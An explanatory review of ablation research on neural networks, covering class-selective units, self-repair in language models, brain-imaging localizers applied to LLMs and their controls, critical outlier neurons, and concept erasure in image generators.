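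Resample ablation replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. The network does produce this value, though perhaps never in combination with the rest of the current activations. The result depends on which input supplies the value. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to which the answer is baseball. A replacement from a prompt about another baseball player might carry the same answer, in which case the ablation would remove very little. They averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect varied a lot from one to the next.

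### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues asked whether a network depends most on the units with the highest class selectivity. They studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole activation map. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

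They then ranked the units by selectivity and by how much damage removing them caused, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. It was −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than others.

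Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how a network works. They noted that they had tested only selectivity for whole classes, such as "cat", and that selectivity for simpler features might be different. A study by Ukita, cited by Amjad and colleagues, gives some evidence that it is. Removing units selective for edge orientation, like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, did more harm in early layers than removing unselective ones.

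Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides the damage. They used a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit in its fifth layer that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Because every class had the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points.

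The bed unit was not exceptional. Removing any one of more than half the units in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing a less selective one, and if anything did less. But the more selective the unit, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

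One weakness of this measure is that it takes the largest loss among 365 classes, which chance will exaggerate. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by rotating the space of activations, as in network dissection, and removing random mixtures of units instead of single units. The worst-hit class lost less than it did when they removed real units, although chance could exaggerate both results equally.

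A unit's selectivity is still only a rough guide to which ability its removal will damage. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each of 365 classes, which class would suffer most from the unit's removal. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing but still wrong for most units.

### Comparing units within a layer

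Amjad and colleagues found another reason why selective units might look unimportant. Selectivity tends to increase from early layers to late ones, while ablation usually does more damage in early layers because later layers depend on their outputs. Combining the layers can therefore hide or reverse the relationship between selectivity and ablation damage that holds within each layer, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

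Suppose that in the first layer, as selectivity rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the damage from removing a unit rises from 4 to 6. In the second layer, as selectivity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the damage rises from 1 to 3. Removing a more selective unit does more damage within each layer, but seems to do less when the two layers are pooled.

Amjad and colleagues tested this in fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each network from different random starting points. They ranked the units by information measures, including a version of class selectivity, and removed increasing numbers from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked units across the whole network, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. But within a single layer, removing the most selective units generally did more damage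 than removing random ones.

This doesn't settle the question for all networks. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found no relationship in the later layers of their convolutional networks. Those networks used batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results when they used it. Amjad and colleagues also removed units in groups, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed them one by one for this comparison.

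### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit that was there throughout its training. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the training procedure tries to minimise:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average class selectivity}$$

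When α is zero, training is unchanged. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network for each setting.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity during training (α = −1) lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity on Tiny ImageNet reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at the strongest.

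A network could reduce the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they remained about as selective as before. Information about classes has to be available near the output, and the penalty seems to have moved it off single units there without removing it.

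These results show that image classifiers can work well with very little class selectivity in single units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, even if it could have been trained to work without them. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit is compatible with both findings.

Networks may develop selective units that they can later do without because those units help early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell within a few epochs everywhere except in the last group of layers. When they strongly penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start, the network ended up clearly less accurate. When they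 introduced the penalty after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as a normal one.

Ranadive and colleagues also removed units from the finished network. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last group of layers it did more. They therefore describe the selective units in the earlier layers as vestiges of the start of training. They don't know how these units help the network learn, and they tested only one design in detail.

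### Two early cases in language models

Radford and colleagues changed the tone of a network's writing by fixing the value of its sentiment neuron, but they didn't remove the neuron. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed it in 2019. Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on performance as equivocal, and Ranadive and colleagues call them mixed. That would make sense if other units held the same information, because the neuron could then be sufficient for the task without being necessary.

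Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported a clearer case in the same year. They studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that controls how much of its state it keeps at each step, and tested whether it chose the right verb in sentences such as "the key to the cabinets is". The network has to retain the information that "key" is singular while it processes the plural "cabinets". They removed units one at a time and found that two of the 1,300 were mainly responsible for retaining the subject's number, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. Without the relevant unit, the network did much worse when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb.

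According to Amjad and colleagues, a 2019 study by Fahim Dalvi and others found that some linguistic properties are concentrated in a few units, while others are spread across many. Removing the units that ranked highest for these properties harmed the network more than removing the same number of low-ranked units.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose two units always have the same activation and the network needs at least one of them. Removing only one does no harm, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Amjad and colleagues found extensive redundancy of this sort in one 500-unit layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They had to remove about 250 units, starting with the most informative, before the network lost its ability to classify images, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

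Researchers usually address this by removing units in groups. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit did the most damage to a chosen place class, that class lost an average of about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen units, since they were selected for the damage they did, but the gap is large.

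Groups also matter for units that look useless on their own. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is on. Neither unit alone provides any information about the answer, so both would get the lowest possible selectivity score, even though together they determine the answer.

Unlike redundancy, where a spare copy already exists, self-repair involves other parts of the network changing their behaviour after the damage. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, rather than single units.

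The study compared two quantities for each layer it removed. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is gone and all later layers have reacted. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because the later layers also lose information they could have used.

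The later layers partly compensated for the loss in two ways. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 added more to the preferred word's score than it normally did. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 10 to the score would lower the score by only about 3.

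Researchers had suspected that a network's ability to cope with damage came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that can cope, but they call this conjecture.

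*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent repair may be a side effect of normal processing. In five of the seven language model families examined, including Llama 3, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled more of it, and when they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar.

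If a layer normally adds 10 and the next one subtracts 3, removing the first also removes the need for the correction, so the net loss is 7. That part can be explained without a repair mechanism. It doesn't fully explain how missing content is replaced. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism could be responsible for the replacement. They found no such pattern of correction in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

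Self-repair in a language model involves no learning, unlike recovery after a brain injury. A stroke patient usually recovers over weeks or months, as the brain changes and the patient practises. A language model compensates within a single run, before it produces the next word, and its weights stay the same. The later layers compute different outputs because their inputs are different. The compensation does not grow stronger with repetition, and it disappears when the researcher restores the missing part. To imitate a patient's recovery, researchers would have to damage a network and then continue training it.

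### When removing units improves performance

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, ran such an experiment on semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "the dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the Agent, the one who acts. The researchers trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and chose up to 20 MLP neurons in each layer whose activations helped to distinguish the roles. They disabled the neurons for one role by setting their weights to zero, trained the model further to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and scored its answers to questions about that role.

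Disabling the Agent neurons lowered the Agent score in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones, by 14.4 points in the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi then tried a similar experiment on two existing model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. They trained only a small answering component on top of the model, then disabled the neurons and did no further training.

| Model | Parameters | Further training after ablation | Change in Agent score (points) |
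|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.4 million | yes | −2.9 |
| Small | 3.2 million | yes | −1.9 |
| Base | 18.9 million | yes | +1.9 |
| Medium | 56.7 million | yes | +14.4 |
| Pythia | 70 million | no | −8.3 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | no | −9.4 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia | 160 million | no | −1.5 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | no | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | no | +0.5 ± 1.5 |

The GPT-2 and Pythia results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations, and disabling random neurons in these models had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the Agent neurons matter in the smaller models of each family and much less in the larger ones. This is probably because larger models spread the information over more units. When Griffiths and Musolesi removed whole attention and MLP layers one at a time, they also found that the larger models depended on more layers.

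The evidence that removing Agent neurons improves a model is much weaker. The results for the first four models each come from a single run, and the scores started very low. The largest model's score on the Agent questions rose from 9.6 to 24.0 out of 100. The scores also change in steps of about one point, which would fit a test of roughly 104 Agent questions, each marked right or wrong. If so, the largest model gained 15 questions, and the two smallest models lost three and two.

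Size alone can't explain the gain either, since a model with 57 million parameters improved by 14.4 points while a Pythia model with 70 million got worse by 8.3. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that the Agent neurons had begun to interfere with the task in their larger models. But those models continued training after the ablation, and disabling some neurons may have changed how they learned. Repeating the training several times, with Agent neurons disabled in some runs and random neurons in others, would help distinguish the two explanations.

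## How is a brain-imaging localizer run on a language model?

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the sentences and nonwords that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. They selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences than to the nonwords, removed them, and tested what the models could still do. Other researchers have since reused the method and disputed what it shows.

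### Selecting the units

The localizer uses 240 twelve-word sentences, such as "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, such as one that begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs". The researchers ran each item through the model separately, keeping at most its first 12 tokens so that both conditions had a similar length. They stored every entry of the residual stream at the end of each block, for the last token only.

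They then compared the size of each unit's activations in the two conditions. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), who followed the same procedure in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, explain that size means the absolute value, ignoring the sign. A unit whose activation averages −6 on sentences and −2 on nonwords therefore counts as responding more strongly to sentences. A unit whose activation is always near 3 on sentences and near −3 on nonwords distinguishes the two perfectly, but it scores about zero because the absolute value hardly changes.

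The score for each unit is the t-value from Welch's t-test, a version of the test that allows the two conditions to vary by different amounts:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_S^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{s_N^2}{n_N}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average sizes on sentences and nonwords, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of items, both 240. If a unit averages 0.9 on sentences and 0.6 on nonwords, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the denominator is about 0.032 and t is about 9.3. Because the two conditions have equal numbers of items, t is d-prime multiplied by the square root of 120 (about 11), so ranking the units by either one gives the same order.

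The units with the highest t-values are called the model's "language network". Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and 131,072 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units and the top 0.125% is 163, rounding down. Like the top-10% rule for voxels, this rule selects some units in any model, whatever those units do.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language localizer on all 18 models mentioned in their study's abstract, but removed language units from ten. They used the other eight, all trained to follow instructions, only to test localizers for reasoning and social understanding. Only Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were used in both sets of tests.

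### Removing the units

Removing the top 1% of language units from the model Mistral-7B made it continue "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The intact model continued the phrase with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after the same number of random units were removed.

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the damage with three collections of language tests. SyntaxGym has 30 subtasks on grammar. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model should assign a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in each pair. GLUE has eight subtasks on broader understanding, such as judging whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion. The table gives the average score on the three collections, out of 100, for four of the models and for all ten together. The random results are averages over three draws.

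| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Random 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues used Cohen's d, a measure similar to d-prime, to summarise the effect of removing 0.125% of the units. Removing language units gave a d of 0.8, conventionally a large effect, while removing random units gave 0.1.

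These averages combine very different results from individual models. Removing just 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its BLiMP score from 81 to 56, where guessing would give 50. Removing 163 units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had little effect, and its SyntaxGym score rose by 0.2 points. In all ten models, though, removing 1% of units did far more damage when they were language units than when they were chosen at random.

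### Responses to new text and the fit to brain data

If the selected units behave like the brain's language areas, they should also respond like them to text that played no part in the selection. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with four kinds of text from earlier brain studies:

- new sentences, which have both word meanings and grammatical structure;
- scrambled lists of real words, which have meanings but no structure;
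- "jabberwocky" sentences, such as one beginning "after the bonter melivered the perlen", which have structure but replace the main words with nonwords;
- scrambled jabberwocky, which has neither.

The brain's language areas respond most to sentences, less to word lists and jabberwocky, and least to scrambled jabberwocky. Across the ten models, the selected units showed a similar pattern and random units did not. The selected units also responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences.

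The two middle conditions are the most informative, because the researchers had chosen the units for how differently they responded to the first and last conditions. The last condition is also a good control for jabberwocky, because both contain the same sorts of words, including real ones such as "the" and "was", and differ only in word order.

The match with brain activity is weaker evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the units' activations to predict fMRI responses in people's language areas, with data from 5 people who read 1,000 separate sentences and 15 who read short passages. Language units predicted the responses better than random units only when the sets were small. For the passages, the advantage was significant in a permutation test at 0.03% and 0.06% of a model's units, but not at 0.125% or above. For the separate sentences, it was significant up to 0.25%. At 1%, the size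 that produced the garbled text, there was no significant advantage in either dataset. A thousand random units probably carry enough information about a sentence to predict the responses nearly as well.

### What the ablation removes

Each unit in this study is an entry of the residual stream, a running total that each block adds to, so zeroing it removes more than one block's contribution. If an entry is 4 after nine blocks and the tenth adds 0.5, zeroing it after block 10 removes all 4.5, including any part that came from the token's embedding. Later blocks can add to the entry again, starting from zero.

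The same entry can also be selected after several blocks. A selection of 1,310 units averages about 41 per block, so it could consist largely of the same few dozen entries, cleared repeatedly. A random selection of 1,310 units would include about 1,100 different entries, most of them cleared only once. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that the language units cluster in certain layers, whereas random units are spread evenly. The two ablations may therefore differ in how concentrated the damage is, as well as in how selective the units are.

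### Are random units a fair control?

AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random units from those the localizer had not selected, and they note that some of these may also be quite selective for language. If so, the comparison understates the difference between the selected units and the random ones. The bigger problem is that a few units in a language model are far more important than the rest, and a random draw will usually miss them.

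*BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few "outlier" dimensions, which involve less than 0.001% of BERT's weights, badly damaged the model's predictions. Disabling the same number of other dimensions, chosen at random, had almost no effect.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even more extreme cases in newer models. They added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero one after another until the model's predictions collapsed. The critical neurons were mostly in the last step of the MLP, which produces the numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed only five. Removing them raised its perplexity from about 11 to more than a million. (A perplexity of 11 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 11 equally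 likely tokens.)

These neurons can look unimportant individually. When two of the three critical neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model were removed, the model still gave "Paris" a 46% probability as the answer to a question about the capital of France, higher than any other answer. Removing the third as well reduced the probability to 0.0005%.

If five of a model's 131,072 units were this important, a random 1% would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time, and would almost never include all five. Showing that removing random units does little damage is therefore a weak test. In the table, removing a random 1% of Gemma-2B's units lowered its score by more than nine points, but removing a random 0.5% lowered it by less than one, perhaps because one of the three draws at 1% included some critical units.

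Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the localizer is likely to pick out outlier units, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Because their activations are so large, these units can also produce large differences between two conditions. Even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the lesion results could come from removing outliers and needn't be evidence of a language network.

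This objection is serious, but using the t-value partly addresses it. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference in means and the standard deviations by 20, so t stays the same. A unit with large activations will rank highly only if those activations also differ consistently between sentences and nonwords.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested the outlier explanation in a follow-up that shares an author, Greta Tuckute, with the original study. They ran the localizer on seven models, contrasting the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the BLiMP pairs. When they ran it separately on two halves of the pairs for the same point of grammar, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units. They then took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the procedure. The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what chance would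 produce. If outliers rose to the top of any ranking, the overlap should have stayed high.

So the localizer doesn't automatically select outliers, but the control doesn't rule out outliers among the units selected with the real labels. Sentences and nonwords differ in so many ways that a critical unit could easily respond differently to them. If that unit were selected, removing it would damage much more than language.

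The way the damage grows suggests that models differ in how they depend on the removed units. Qin and colleagues found that performance collapses suddenly once the last critical neuron is gone. Gemma-2B's 24-point drop after losing 46 units resembles this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more gradually, from 77 to 75, 72, 69 and 56 as it lost more units, as one would expect if many units each contributed a little.

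Later studies have used stricter controls. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), another study of critical neurons, compares them with random neurons from the same parts of the model and with neurons with unusually large weights. Removing either control group did less damage than removing the critical neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing random neurons reduced all four test scores to zero only when the share of neurons removed approached 10%.

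Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, drew 15 random sets of units instead of three and added the lowest-ranked units as a second control. On social and mathematical tests, removing the top units did no more damage than removing the controls. This result concerns different localizers, but it shows that the choice of control matters. The code for AlKhamissi and colleagues' original study can also select the least selective units or run the localizer on an untrained model, but the published language lesions use only random units as controls. A better control for those lesions would match each selected unit with an unselected one from the same layer that usually has activations of similar size.

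### Could general damage look like a language deficit?

If the selected units serve language in particular, removing them should spare other abilities, as aphasia often does. But SyntaxGym, BLiMP and GLUE are all language tests, and a model that has stopped working altogether would fail them too. Garbled output such as "Foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" could also come from either language-specific or general damage.

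AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't perform any task presented in words. They say this limitation applies to every task because these models receive only text. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means the experiment can't distinguish a loss of language from a loss of all abilities.

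A test could avoid this problem by measuring how well the damaged model predicts the next token in C++ code or a list of equations, with no instructions in English. The language units respond less to such text, so removing them should harm these predictions less. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded these responses but did not report this lesion test.

Within GLUE, removing 1% of the units lowered scores on grammar and sentiment judgements much more than on two subtasks that involve inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference subtasks may rely on other units. But four of the ten intact models scored below 50 on GLUE overall, so their scores on some subtasks may have had little room to fall.

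Hanna and colleagues also object that zeroing can do general damage by giving the later blocks abnormal values. Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly answer this in their follow-up. For each of BLiMP's 67 points of grammar, they used half of the sentence pairs to select the top 1% of units, zeroed those units, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed random units. Altering the selected units still did more damage than altering random ones when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

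This makes it less likely that zeroing alone explains the original result, although the follow-up used a different contrast and mostly different models. The follow-up's effects also varied widely by model. The average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, less than the average for random units across all the models.

### What the contrast leaves in

In a brain scan, subtracting the response to nonwords from the response to sentences removes activity due to seeing letters and sounding them out. A language model does neither, since it receives tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while nonwords break into several fragments. If a nonword takes three tokens on average, the 12-token limit keeps only the first four nonwords of a string but most or all of a sentence. The researchers record at the last token, which will often be a whole word in the sentence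 condition and a fragment in the nonword condition.

The conditions being contrasted therefore also differ in ways that have little to do with understanding, such as how common the tokens are and how easily the model can predict them. The weaker response to lists of real words is evidence against an explanation based on familiarity alone, since those lists also consist of familiar words. But sentences are easier to predict than scrambled words, and jabberwocky is probably easier to predict than scrambled jabberwocky, so a unit that tracked predictability could produce much the same pattern as one that tracked meaning and grammar.

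Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are much more closely matched, because the two sentences in a pair may differ by a single word. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that other differences can still remain. Some of the units they identified seemed to serve agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. To check whether these units responded to grammar or to odd wording, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, and ran the localizer on the result. The units it selected overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

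Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly respond to grammar, because the units for different types of agreement overlapped somewhat more with each other, by 15% to 23%. But the agreement units overlapped by only 6% to 8% with units for other points of grammar, which is less than their overlap with units that respond to a change of wording.

A broad contrast can also make many separate sets of units look like one. No unit in any of the seven models was in the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar, and the top 1% for some pairs of points had almost no units in common. This is evidence against a general set of grammar units in these models, though different types of agreement share some units.

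Hanna and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's parts that preserves at least 85% of its performance on the task when every other connection carries values from a contrasting input. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five tested other abilities, such as recalling capital cities. The median overlap between circuits, measured as intersection over union, was 0.15 for pairs of language-form tasks and 0.11 for pairs with one task of each kind.

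That is little evidence of a single language network. However, a circuit for one language-form task generally did better on other language-form tasks than on the remaining tasks, so the circuits may share something that their overlap doesn't capture. The top 1% of units in a sentences-versus-nonwords contrast could likewise include units that do different jobs.

### Localizers in image generators

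Researchers have also applied the procedure to models that turn random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a written prompt. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to stop a model from drawing a chosen thing, such as a parachute. Developers may want to do this for sexual images or copyrighted characters.

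Li and colleagues use a much larger unit than the language studies do. Their unit is a whole linear module, a table of weights that transforms one long list of numbers into another. They compare it to a voxel because it contains many artificial neurons. They run the model with a prompt that describes the concept, which they call the task state, and with an empty prompt, which they call rest. At every step, they calculate one number from each module's input and output, which gives each module one curve per state. They select the modules whose two curves are not significantly correlated, and retrain only those until the concept no longer appears.

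Li and colleagues tested the method on six concepts. Under five kinds of attack designed to bring back the erased concept, it had the lowest average failure rate of the erasure methods they compared. But successful erasure doesn't by itself show that the model represented the concept in the modules they retrained, because retraining other modules might also have worked.

The selection rule also differs from a brain localizer in two important ways. First, an empty prompt is a poor control for "a parachute", because the difference between them includes every effect of having a prompt at all. A prompt for some other object would isolate the parachute better. Second, a correlation compares the shapes of two curves but not their heights. If a module responded exactly twice as strongly at every step when the prompt mentioned a parachute, its two curves would be perfectly correlated and the method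 would not select it. A sentences-versus-nonwords localizer selects units by that kind of difference in strength.

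## Do models have separate units for language, reasoning and understanding other minds?

People with aphasia can often still do arithmetic and work out what someone else is thinking. To look for a similar separation in language models, researchers try to locate units for language, reasoning and Theory of Mind. They then remove one set at a time and check whether only the matching ability suffers. Four studies have done this in different ways, and their results disagree.

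### Localizers for hard sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two more localizers from brain imaging. To find a counterpart of the Multiple Demand network, they contrasted hard addition and subtraction problems (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). To find a counterpart of the Theory of Mind network, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They used the same procedure as for the language localizer, except that they averaged each unit's activation over all tokens instead of using only the last one.

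Researchers removed the top 1% of units from ten models. They tested reasoning with multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty, and Theory of Mind with short stories in which someone moves an object. In some stories, a character is away when the object moves and so has a false belief about where it is.

If the selected units serve demanding reasoning, removing them should hurt performance more on harder questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw this clearly in only three of the ten models. Removing the Theory of Mind units had the expected effect in four models. One model, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, showed the effect for reasoning but not for Theory of Mind.

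Even these few positive cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study grouped the models by whether the ablation had the expected effect, then reported a significant result for the group in which it did. If the scores of ten models varied by chance, a few would show the expected pattern, and averaging those few would make it look reliable. Testing the same models on a second set of questions could show whether the effect reappears, but the study used only one test for each ability.

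In August 2025, Jamaa and colleagues tried the same two localizers on eleven language models and five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They used three Theory of Mind tests and three mathematics tests. The top 1% of units mattered no more than the control units. On all three Theory of Mind tests, removing the arithmetic units lowered scores more than removing the Theory of Mind units. This is strong evidence against the Theory of Mind localizer, because units that serve an ability should matter more to it than units chosen for something else.

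Jamaa and colleagues also found that, on one mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. They describe the lowest-ranked units as the least active, but they chose the units with the lowest t-values, which are negative. This means the units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones. These units may well help with arithmetic too, which could explain the result and makes them a poor control. Units with t-values near zero would make a better one.

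### A larger test of social understanding

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) replaced the twenty stories with 1,400 new ones. They also asked whether Theory of Mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Brain-imaging studies suggest the two abilities overlap in people.

The researchers had the language model GPT-5 write new stories modelled on those from earlier brain studies. Some pairs of target and control versions are very closely matched. In one pair, both versions tell the same story, in which Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The target version asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the control version asks how much money he ends up with.

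They ran several versions of the localizer on 20 models, removing at most 1% of the units each time. As a control, they removed an equal number of units with t-values near zero, which didn't distinguish the two kinds of story. On average, removing the selected units did more damage to both Theory of Mind and pragmatics, but the difference was small. In their statistical model, removing the selected units had an effect of 0.25 on Theory of Mind, only 0.06 more than removing the controls. Removing the controls therefore did about three quarters as much damage.

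Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear drop on two tests of general language ability, but couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language did. The extra damage came mainly from localizers about beliefs. A localizer about communicative intentions, which should be especially relevant to pragmatics, didn't produce it.

Removing some of the selected units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are and what state they are in, about as much as it harmed the social abilities. Following a story about someone looking for keys that have moved requires both entity tracking and an understanding of beliefs. These units might therefore track objects, and contribute to understanding other minds only because many of the tests involve objects that move.

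### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

These three studies chose units by how differently the units respond to two kinds of text. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead chose MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

Resample ablation measures a neuron's effect directly by replacing its activation with the value it takes on a contrasting input. The smallest of the six models in this study has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, so testing them one at a time would take about 1.3 million runs for each pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once.

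Take the inputs "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", where the correct next words are "are" and "is". The researchers run the model on both and record every neuron's activation. They also calculate a gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes as the neuron's activation changes. The attribution is the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient:

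$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on each input, and $L$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative answer.

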